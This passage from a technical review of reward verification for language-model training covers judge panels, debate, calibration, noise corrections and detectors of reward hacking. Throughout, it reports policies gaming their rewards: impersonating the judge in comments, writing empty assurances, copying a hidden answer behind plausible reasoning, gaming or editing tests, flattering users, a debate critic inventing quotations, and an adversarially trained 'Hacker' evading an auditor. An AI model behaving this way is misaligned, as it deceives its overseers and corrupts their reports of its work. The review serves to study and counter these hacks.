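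Two anchors with unrelated errors solve this. Let R be the panel's average score, ē its error, and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the two anchors. The auditor subtracts each anchor from R and computes how the two differences vary together:

Cov(R − anchor₁, R − anchor₂) = Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

The anchors' errors drop out because they are unrelated to each other and to the panel's error. This assumption is most plausible when the anchors work differently, for example when one is an exact answer check and another is a separate judge.

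Real anchors are hard to find where they matter most. Two learned anchors from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to disagree about which answers were better. On mathematics, where one anchor was an exact check, the resulting guarantee was in all 855 settings too loose to be useful. The researchers had 80 prompts for the estimate and calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

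The same study compared ways of combining five judges that chose among 32 answers from a very small model. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of prompts, and the worst-case and penalised rules did so for 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. A perfect selector would have picked a correct answer for about 37%. The choice of rule hardly mattered, but using all five judges was better than using one by 2.8 points on average.

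### Panels of language-model judges in training

In most studies of judge panels, the panel scores a fixed set of answers, but a few studies use the panel as the reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. An evaluator read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, then collapsed as training continued. By then the solutions contained empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

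The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. This negative result is stronger than it may seem, because averaging logarithms already lets one low probability reduce the reward sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. The policy still found stock phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly.

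Outside evidence worked better than extra evaluators. Showing a single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

Judges on a panel can also share false negatives. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges had to be strict to teach the models when to abstain, but strict judges also rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia.

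Only 12 of the 750 training questions were about capitals of former states that a Llama policy could already name. After a strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers in training, the policy refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. Changing the verdicts by hand in a copy of one judge's verdicts confirmed that the rejections caused the refusals. The policy refused 31% of the new questions when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were rejected. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem.

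A majority vote of five equally strict judges did not help. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two policies trained on it refused to answer for 85% and 95% of the capitals they could previously name. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. These false negatives did more harm than slowing training, because the policy could avoid them by refusing every question in the category.

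Ensembles remove errors that only one member makes, and they beat a single reward model in most of the comparisons above. They also reduce the need for a large KL penalty, so the policy has more room to improve. But they multiply the compute needed for scoring and don't remove errors that the members share, which the policy can still exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* finds that outputs learned against one judge can also score well with other strong judges, so a hack need not target the whole panel.

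Training experiments have covered only the simpler rules for combining verifiers. Researchers have trained policies on the mean, median, worst case and penalised mean of reward models' scores, and on the average or majority vote of language-model judges. More elaborate methods, which weight judges by accuracy or try to model their common errors, have mostly been tested on fixed sets of answers. *RoPoLL* (2026), for example, uses 13 open models and three existing datasets to test a rule designed to withstand badly faulty judges.

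A developer who can run two verifiers should look for two that work differently, such as a test suite and a judge, before adding a second judge. Calibrating a panel of verifiers includes measuring how much their errors overlap, which requires labelled examples.

### Debate as a second opinion

Debate gives the judge an argument to check, instead of adding votes as an ensemble does. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides which is right. A judge that can't find a mistake in a long solution may still recognise it when the opposing model points to the line.

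Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. Each episode ran as follows:

1. The policy, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, in the role of Bob, reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides, eight times independently, whether Alice's final answer is correct.
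4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training against the same judge without Bob, and with training on the true answers as a practical ceiling. In the two conditions that used the judge, they used the true answers only to measure results.

Without Bob, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob debating Alice, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers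 from wrong ones. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without Bob.

The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because when no true answers exist, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. However, debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking.

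An experiment with a weaker judge is less open to this objection because it compares two forms of debate. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Debate then protected the judge less well, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique restored most of the benefit and brought accuracy close to that of debate with the stronger judge. The reply had not helped the stronger judge.

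The arguments were often poor. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Even with the normal judge, Bob learned to quibble over wording and almost stopped conceding, although the default instructions were to confirm correct solutions. Bob was rewarded only for winning, so training reinforced these tactics when they worked.

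Bob can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words, enforced with a penalty, kept the game balanced but also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle mistake at length. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

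Debates that allowed draws did no better than training without Bob. Neither did debates against a fixed critic, which suggests that the critic has to improve along with the policy. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing it one. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob learned this slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions when trained to do so directly. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in persuading a noisy judge.

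Other evidence on debate is mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and others in which debate raised accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. They attribute the difference from their own results partly to that study's easier problems, which its policy could mostly solve before training. Their own experiment covers one type of task, with a policy and judge from the same model family. Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, because a judge can check a disputed step. In a dispute over the quality of an essay or advice, the judge may have to rely on which side sounds more convincing.

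## Calibrating a judge

An ensemble or a debate may improve a judge's verdicts, but the developer still needs labelled examples to measure how often those verdicts are right. A judge is calibrated if each score it gives matches the fraction of answers with that score that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 should be correct.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an auditor sorts labelled answers into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and reality, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

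ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − mean score|

Suppose half the answers fall in a bin with a mean score of 0.8, and 70% of them are correct. The other half have a mean score of 0.3, and 30% are correct. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A useless judge can have an ECE of zero. If half of all answers are correct and the judge scores every answer 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one answer from another. The Brier score penalises this as well as bad calibration. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

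Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

The table compares three invented judges on a set of answers of which half are correct.

| Scores | Correct answer ranked above wrong one | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every answer | never (all tied) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 if correct, 0.5 if wrong | always | 0.45 | 0.205 |
| 0.95 if correct, 0.05 if wrong | always | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The second judge ranks answers perfectly, but its scores are poor probabilities. A Platt fit can repair such a judge with two parameters. It converts the score s to log-odds, stretches and shifts the result, and converts it back:

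calibrated score = σ(a · log(s / (1 − s)) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The auditor chooses the a and b that best fit the labels. For example, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) fitted a = 0.718 and b = −0.799 to one language-model judge. These values turned a raw score of 0.8 into 0.55. As long as a is positive, the fit never changes the order of the answers, so it cannot correct a bad ranking.

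Developers often choose a judge by how well it ranks answers, which leaves its scale unchecked. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more is acceptable. A judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 puts them in the same order but accepts none, while the worker accepts three. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI output in their own occupations. All 33 ranked answers better than chance, but the share of answers they found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

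The scale of a judge's scores matters less for standard GRPO, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the advantages. But an auditor needs the right scale to estimate how often the policy is correct, or to withhold rewards below some level of confidence.

A judge's scale also depends on its prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026) tested 60 combinations of judge model and design, and all were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. Yet the study's measure of leniency fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Developers should therefore recalibrate a judge after rewriting its prompt.

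### Correcting an observed pass rate

Many judges only accept or reject, and then calibration means measuring the two error rates. The language-model verifier that Gupta and Joshi report on for MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J is 0.502. How much its acceptance is worth depends on how good the policy is:

| Policy's true accuracy | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
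|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.6% | 22% |
| 50% | 58.7% | 71% |
| 90% | 78.8% | 96% |

In the first row, 10 of 100 attempts are correct. The judge accepts about 8 of those and about 30 of the 90 wrong ones, so only about 8 of the 38 accepted answers are correct. A judge that looks adequate on easy problems can therefore reward mostly wrong answers on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

The calculation also works in reverse. The judge accepts a share FPR + J × accuracy of all answers, so

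accuracy = (share accepted − FPR) / J

If the judge accepts 60% of a policy's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.60 − 0.336) / 0.502, or about 53%. Roughly a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong, but the formula doesn't show which ones.

This estimate is sensitive to the measured error rates. The same 60% acceptance rate would imply an accuracy of 57% if the true false-positive rate were 28.6%, and 47% if it were 38.6%. An acceptance rate below the measured false-positive rate of 33.6% would give a negative accuracy, which in a large sample would show that the measured rates no longer apply.

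### Correcting the policy gradient

Developers who know the error rates can also correct the training signal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways of doing so. The backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

For the judge above, an accepted attempt now earns about 1.32 and a rejected one about −0.67. A correct attempt has an 83.8% chance of acceptance, so it earns 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 ≈ 1 on average. A wrong attempt earns 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67 ≈ 0 on average. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give, but individual rewards become noisier, and the noise grows as J approaches zero.

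The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights each accepted attempt by FNR and each rejected one by FNR − 1, so that the average update points in the right direction. Here the weights are 0.162 and −0.838, which average to zero for a correct attempt and −0.502 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong attempts less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. The false-positive rate affects only the strength of this effect. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected.

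GRPO's group comparison cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so applying either correction before it has no effect. Cai and colleagues therefore apply theirs afterwards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the comparison, either by dropping the division by the standard deviation or by dividing by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

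Both teams report gains. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, and added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of two existing reward models on about 1,500 grade-school math problems, then trained two small policies. Without the division by the standard deviation, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on mathematics. On programming, with a third reward model, it added 0.1 and 1.5 points.

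There are two reasons to be cautious about the results of El Mansouri and colleagues. First, the researchers use one pair of error rates for all prompts. Without the division, the correction therefore only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.7 for the reward model behind the 6.7-point gain. A developer could get the same effect without measuring error rates, by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. Second, the runs seem to vary a lot by chance. In one comparison, the researchers applied the backward correction but kept the ordinary division. By their own argument this should change nothing, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%.

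Both methods also assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a case where this assumption fails. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were the model's own mistakes. Earlier researchers had found that the same data did little harm to training, but 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right or doubtful, so Zhu and Kang removed them.

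The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 with wrong references for every problem than with clean references. When half the problems had wrong references, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, and both ended more than 3 points below the clean result. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction failed even though it had the true error rates.

The average error rate is of little use here because the errors are concentrated in particular problems. If a problem's reference answer is the policy's most common mistake, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts that mistake every time. Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is then negative for that problem, even if it is positive across the whole dataset, so training with a correction based on the average reinforces the mistake.

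Repairing the references does work. Zhu and Kang corrected the faulty references in a set of 600 database-query tasks, and five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original versions than on the corrected ones. An exploitable false positive should similarly defeat the corrections, because the policy's outputs determine when it occurs, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested this.

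### Training on a calibrated probability

A developer can also use the judge's probability as the reward, so that a doubtful answer earns less than a clearly correct one. Agnihotri and Kapoor used as their judge a model of about 26 billion parameters that their employer, FuturixAI, built for general decision-making. It reads a problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text or seeing a reference answer. The researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". They then calibrated the judge with Platt scaling, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and froze it.

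They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps with each of four rewards. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 was as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key, within the noise of the evaluation. The judge also stayed fairly well calibrated on the policy's own answers, which the researchers had not used to fit it. Over 25,600 answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, against 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Its average score was 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and the researchers found no sign of reward hacking.

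This doesn't show that calibration caused the improvement. The ordinary judge had received the same kind of Platt fit to the same labels, and no run used either judge without one. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could also be chance. The company was testing its own model, with one run per reward. The policy was small and trained for only 100 steps against a judge about 15 times its size, so a stronger policy or a longer run might expose weaknesses in the judge that these runs didn't.

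The judge became overconfident on hard problems. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts, using a reward that also gave partial credit for correct steps. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained with the judge reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key, a gap again within the noise.

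Much of this overconfidence may come from the mix of right and wrong answers. A calibrated score depends on the share of correct answers in the calibration set, which was 36%. If the judge scores right and wrong answers exactly as before but only 17% of answers are correct, an answer it scores 0.7 is correct only about 46% of the time. The same effect would explain why the judge was slightly underconfident on the full training set, where the policy's share of correct answers was well above 36%.

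Parameters fitted to one subject can also fail on another. With parameters fitted to mathematics, the judge had an ECE of 0.142 on computer programs, and only 74% of the programs it had originally scored above 0.9 were correct. Refitting the parameters to 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE to 0.090.

### Calibrated on average, wrong where it counts

A perfectly calibrated judge can be useless for training. Suppose a policy solves an easy problem in 75% of attempts and a hard one in 25%. A judge that scores every attempt at the easy problem 0.75 and every attempt at the hard one 0.25 is calibrated, and its scores correlate with correctness across the two problems. But all attempts at the same problem get the same score, so every advantage in GRPO is zero.

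Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The correlation between a judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When the judge had to choose the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect chooser would make over a random one.

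Part of the problem was coarse scoring, which left 67% of pairs tied. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. Developers who train with group comparisons should therefore check how well a judge agrees with labels within each prompt and how often it produces ties.

A judge may also be calibrated overall but not for particular kinds of answer. Suppose it gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of short and long answers, and 90% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, so the judge appears calibrated even though it underrates short answers and overrates long ones.

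*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which requires scores to be accurate at each level of confidence within each of many groups. The method adjusts a judge's scores using a numerical summary of the text, so it can reduce some biases that nobody has identified. Its guarantee is stronger for groups that the developer lists, such as longer answers or answers from the judge's own model family. The method lowered the error within groups on five sets of pairwise preferences, but these results don't show whether it improves training.

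### Keeping weak judges

With several judges and enough labels, a developer can calibrate the panel as a whole. The usual advice is to keep the most accurate judges and drop the others. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that this discards useful information. If a judge's errors are independent of the others', the best weight for its vote is

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of +0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85. The second judge is just as informative, because the opposite of its verdict is right 70% of the time. Only a judge at exactly 50% adds nothing.

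Li compared full panels of judges against only the five most accurate on four benchmarks, using half of each benchmark's labels for calibration. After calibration, the full panel had a lower log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, on all four. The largest difference was on RewardBench 2, where the full panel of 174 reward models had a log loss of 0.006 and the best five had 0.013.

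Those figures mean that the right verdict typically gets a probability of about 99.4% and 98.7%, so the practical difference is small. Running 174 models on every episode would cost far more than running five. Before calibration, dropping the weak judges sometimes made the panel's verdicts more accurate, so the advice applies mainly when the developer wants reliable probabilities. The benchmarks are also fixed sets of answers, but in training the policy might learn to trigger a weak judge's errors, which would make that judge's fitted weight wrong.

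### Drift

Calibration describes a judge's performance on a particular mix of answers, and training changes the mix. In the example of the judge biased towards length, half of the answers scored 0.8 were long. If the policy learns to write longer answers and that share rises to 90%, only 72% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, even though the judge has not changed. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that the same problem arises when choosing which pairs of answers to send to a judge, because biases that cancel out on the calibration set may not cancel out on the chosen pairs.

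The error rates can change too, as with the verifier that accepted far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. Gupta and Joshi report that it also rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

Outdated error rates can make a correction misleading. Suppose a developer measures the 33.6% false-positive rate before training, and the policy then learns to write more convincing mistakes, which raises the rate to 60%. If the policy's true accuracy stays at 50%, the judge's acceptance rate climbs from 59% to 72%. With the old rates, the correction formula gives an accuracy of 76%, so the developer wrongly sees a 26-point improvement.

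Rewards derived from the policy itself can drift especially fast. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward was agreement with the majority of the policy's own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

The remedy is to repeat the measurement on the policy's current outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on those outputs at the start and end of training, but a developer who acts on the rates needs them more often. Each time, the auditor labels a random sample of recent episodes, including rejected ones, and recomputes the error rates or refits a and b. Planted mistakes are a poor substitute because a policy's own mistakes may be much harder to spot. El Mansouri and colleagues, for example, made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones.

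The number of labels needed depends on their purpose. A hundred were enough to improve the fit for computer programs. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that about 750 correct and 750 wrong answers are enough to estimate J to within 0.11 with 95% confidence. But if a new hack accounts for 1% of accepted answers, a random sample of 100 accepted answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

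## Finding anomalies among highly rewarded episodes

A random sample of accepted answers can easily miss a new hack while it is still rare, so an auditor needs to choose which episodes to examine. The episodes with the highest rewards are the natural place to look, because training reinforces a hack only if it earns a high reward.

Among highly rewarded episodes, the reward itself does little to distinguish hacks from good behavior. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared 500 good answers with 500 exploitative ones, all with a reward above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits, so an auditor needs some other measurement to tell them apart.

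### Unusual is not the same as wrong

An anomaly detector compares each episode with a reference set of normal ones. The two obvious reference sets fail in opposite ways. If the reference set is the starting model's answers, a real improvement can look as unusual as a hack. For example, a short geometry proof would be an outlier if the starting model solved such problems only with long calculations.

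If the reference is the policy's current output, a hack stands out only while it is rare, because once 90% of answers use it, the outliers are the answers that don't.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that classical anomaly detection is inadequate for large language models. Older detectors count how often an agent visits each state or check its behaviour against fixed rules, but many hacks now depend on the meaning of the text. Newer detectors therefore try to represent episodes numerically in a way that separates hacks from honest work.

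### Distance from the starting model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a latent vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from that vector alone. Training favours vectors that predict which of two answers people preferred, and penalises vectors that keep other information about the text. Ideally, the compression removes details that don't matter to people, such as sheer length.

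The detector then works in four steps:

1. InfoRM converts a set of the starting model's answers and a set of the current policy's answers into latent vectors.
2. The auditor computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the starting model's vectors. For each vector s from the current policy, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. It converts d² into a p-value, the probability that an answer from the starting model would lie at least that far out. If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has numbers.
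4. It flags answers with a p-value below 0.01 and tracks the flagged share during training. Miao and colleagues call this share the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against the normal spread in that direction. Suppose each vector has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 2 in the first number has d² = (2/1)² = 4 and a p-value of 0.14, so it passes. An answer that differs by only 0.4 in the second number has d² = (0.4/0.1)² = 16 and a p-value of 0.0003, so the auditor flags it. When the researchers used ordinary distance instead, hacks and honest answers overlapped heavily.

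They tested the idea on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. In the plots, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacks lie far from the starting model's answers, while the policy's other answers mostly overlap with the starting model's. When policies trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Using this measure to decide when to stop training gave better policies than a KL penalty did.

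The plots show a clear separation, but they don't show what share of the flagged answers were hacks or what share of the hacks the detector missed. The labels are also narrow, because the researchers told GPT-4 to call an answer a hack if it was severely repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Answers with these faults are easy to spot and differ greatly from normal ones, so a distance measure ought to find them. A confident fabrication written in the starting model's usual style would be much harder to detect.

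The threshold of 0.01 suggests that the detector flags 1% of honest answers, but the true rate is probably higher because the researchers remove the starting model's most unusual answers to bring the reference set closer to a normal distribution. Removing them makes the covariance smaller, so ordinary answers look more extreme.

Miao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether the detector mistakes improvements for hacks. They also trained policies with a penalty proportional to the distance, which should lower quality if many outliers are improvements. With Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy in 28.2% of comparisons and the unpenalised one in 24.2%, and the rest were ties. On harmlessness prompts, where hacks were more common, the figures were 39.2% and 16.3%. The penalty did not visibly lower quality, but a short training run on chat data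 offers few chances to discover a new and better kind of answer.

The method also depends on InfoRM's compression. In the latent space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks.

### Training an auditor against a policy that seeks exploits

Measuring distance from the starting model doesn't distinguish exploitation from other departures. In a method called Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues train a classifier, the Auditor, to detect exploitation, and a policy, the Hacker, to supply examples of it. The Hacker learns to earn high reward from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small neural network that takes the reward model's internal activations just before the final score as input and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. It also keeps training on older exploits that it still misses, so that it doesn't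 forget them as the Hacker changes tactics.

The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred in the reward model's training data. Choosing the exploits is harder, because the Hacker sometimes earns its reward with a good answer. The researchers therefore score each of the Hacker's answers by

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the Hacker's answer's reward minus the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards. C compares two directions inside the reward model: from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. If the rejected answer scores 0.4, the preferred one 0.6 and the Hacker's 0.9, G is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Suspicion is then 1.2 if C is 0.2, and 0.15 if C is 0.9.

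This filter assumes that better answers improve on the rejected one in the same way the preferred answer does. An answer that is better for a new reason would look like an exploit.

The experiments covered flattery of the user's opinions, padding with extra length, and programs that game visible tests. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The Auditor's average AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.78 when the filter used only G and 0.74 with no filter. Choosing the exploits using true measures of task performance gave 0.80, so the filter did about as well as verified labels.

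The paper also reports that the Auditor misclassified only 4.4% to 8.6% of answers, whether good or exploitative. Error rates that low would imply an average AUC of at least 0.88, so they must come from an easier test. In the comparison of 500 good and 500 exploitative answers, the Auditor assigned an average probability of being genuine of 0.89 to the good answers and 0.21 to the exploitative ones. But the good answers came from the same kind of preference data as the Auditor's genuine examples, so the Auditor may partly have learned to recognise where an answer came from. The result doesn't show how it would score a good answer unlike any in that data.

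Using the Auditor to discount suspicious rewards reduced hacking. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of programs that gamed the tests was 56.9% after ordinary training and 18.4% with the Auditor. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor, lowered the share only to 32.3%.

The Auditor was fairly specific to the faults it was trained on. An Auditor trained on flattery could detect padding, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from test gaming gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and it can't detect faults that the preference data itself favours.

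### Hacks hidden behind plausible reasoning

Some hacks leave little trace in the text. In one experimental setting, the prompt for a math problem contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The policy learns to copy this number and write a plausible derivation that ends with it. The researchers can detect this by replacing the number with a wrong one and checking whether the policy still reaches the right answer, but an auditor who doesn't know the prompt contains the answer can't run that test.

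*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes a test that does not require knowing the loophole. TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, cuts the policy's reasoning short at several points, makes it answer immediately each time, and records the reward. If the reasoning does real work, the policy should need most of it to earn the reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept, as in these two invented cases:

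| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for an honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Reward for a copied answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose sharply when the model began to use the hint, and stayed flat in a model that did not hack. Reasoning length did not reveal the hacking. But a high score shows only that the policy didn't need its written reasoning, so a policy that has become good enough to see the answer at once will also score highly. A hack that takes a lot of work, such as finding a way to overwrite the tests, may score low.

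*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* looks for the difference in how the model computes its output. Each response's fingerprint is a compressed gradient, computed for a small set of parameters added to the five layers that change the model's internal representation most. A standard clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups, and a reviewer reads the 16 most typical responses in each to decide which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, the reviewer was a strong language model.

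On programming problems with a planted hint, the fingerprints reached an F1 of about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. On multiple-choice logic questions, where the hack is a lucky guess with faulty reasoning, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 40%. The comparison slightly favours the fingerprints, because the other two methods had no reviewed examples. On mathematics problems, the fingerprints identified hacks from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant.

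The method got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. The same weakness should appear when hacks are very rare. If only 1% of responses were hacks, the algorithm might well split the honest responses into two groups and scatter the hacks between them. The experiments focus on the period between these extremes.

The researchers also used the fingerprints to choose examples for further training. On mathematics, 88% of the responses they kept passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE. Fine-tuning on those responses gave 37.1% true accuracy, compared with 35.0% for TRACE and 32.0% for random selection. A model trained without hints reached 48.4%, so filtering recovered only part of the loss.

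### Comparing episodes and reading logs

A language model can also look for anomalies by reading several episodes side by side. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 long coding conversations, 249 of them free of hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and software engineers checked them. The benchmark is called TRACE but is unrelated to the truncation test of the same name.

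GPT-5.2, the best detector, had an F1 of 0.45 when it read one conversation at a time and 0.63 when it read ten together. This F1 averages the scores for hacked and honest conversations, which were evenly split, so random guessing would give about 0.5. By this measure, GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing when it read conversations singly. Claude Opus 4.5 improved even more when it could compare conversations, by 34 points. On single conversations, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

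The researchers also measured how well detectors named the type of hack they had found. Scores were between 0.6 and 0.95 for mechanical hacks, such as editing a test, but between 0.0 and 0.4 for hacks that depend on context or intent, such as misusing a tool or exploiting leaked information. Detectors often cleared a conversation because the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about its shortcut.

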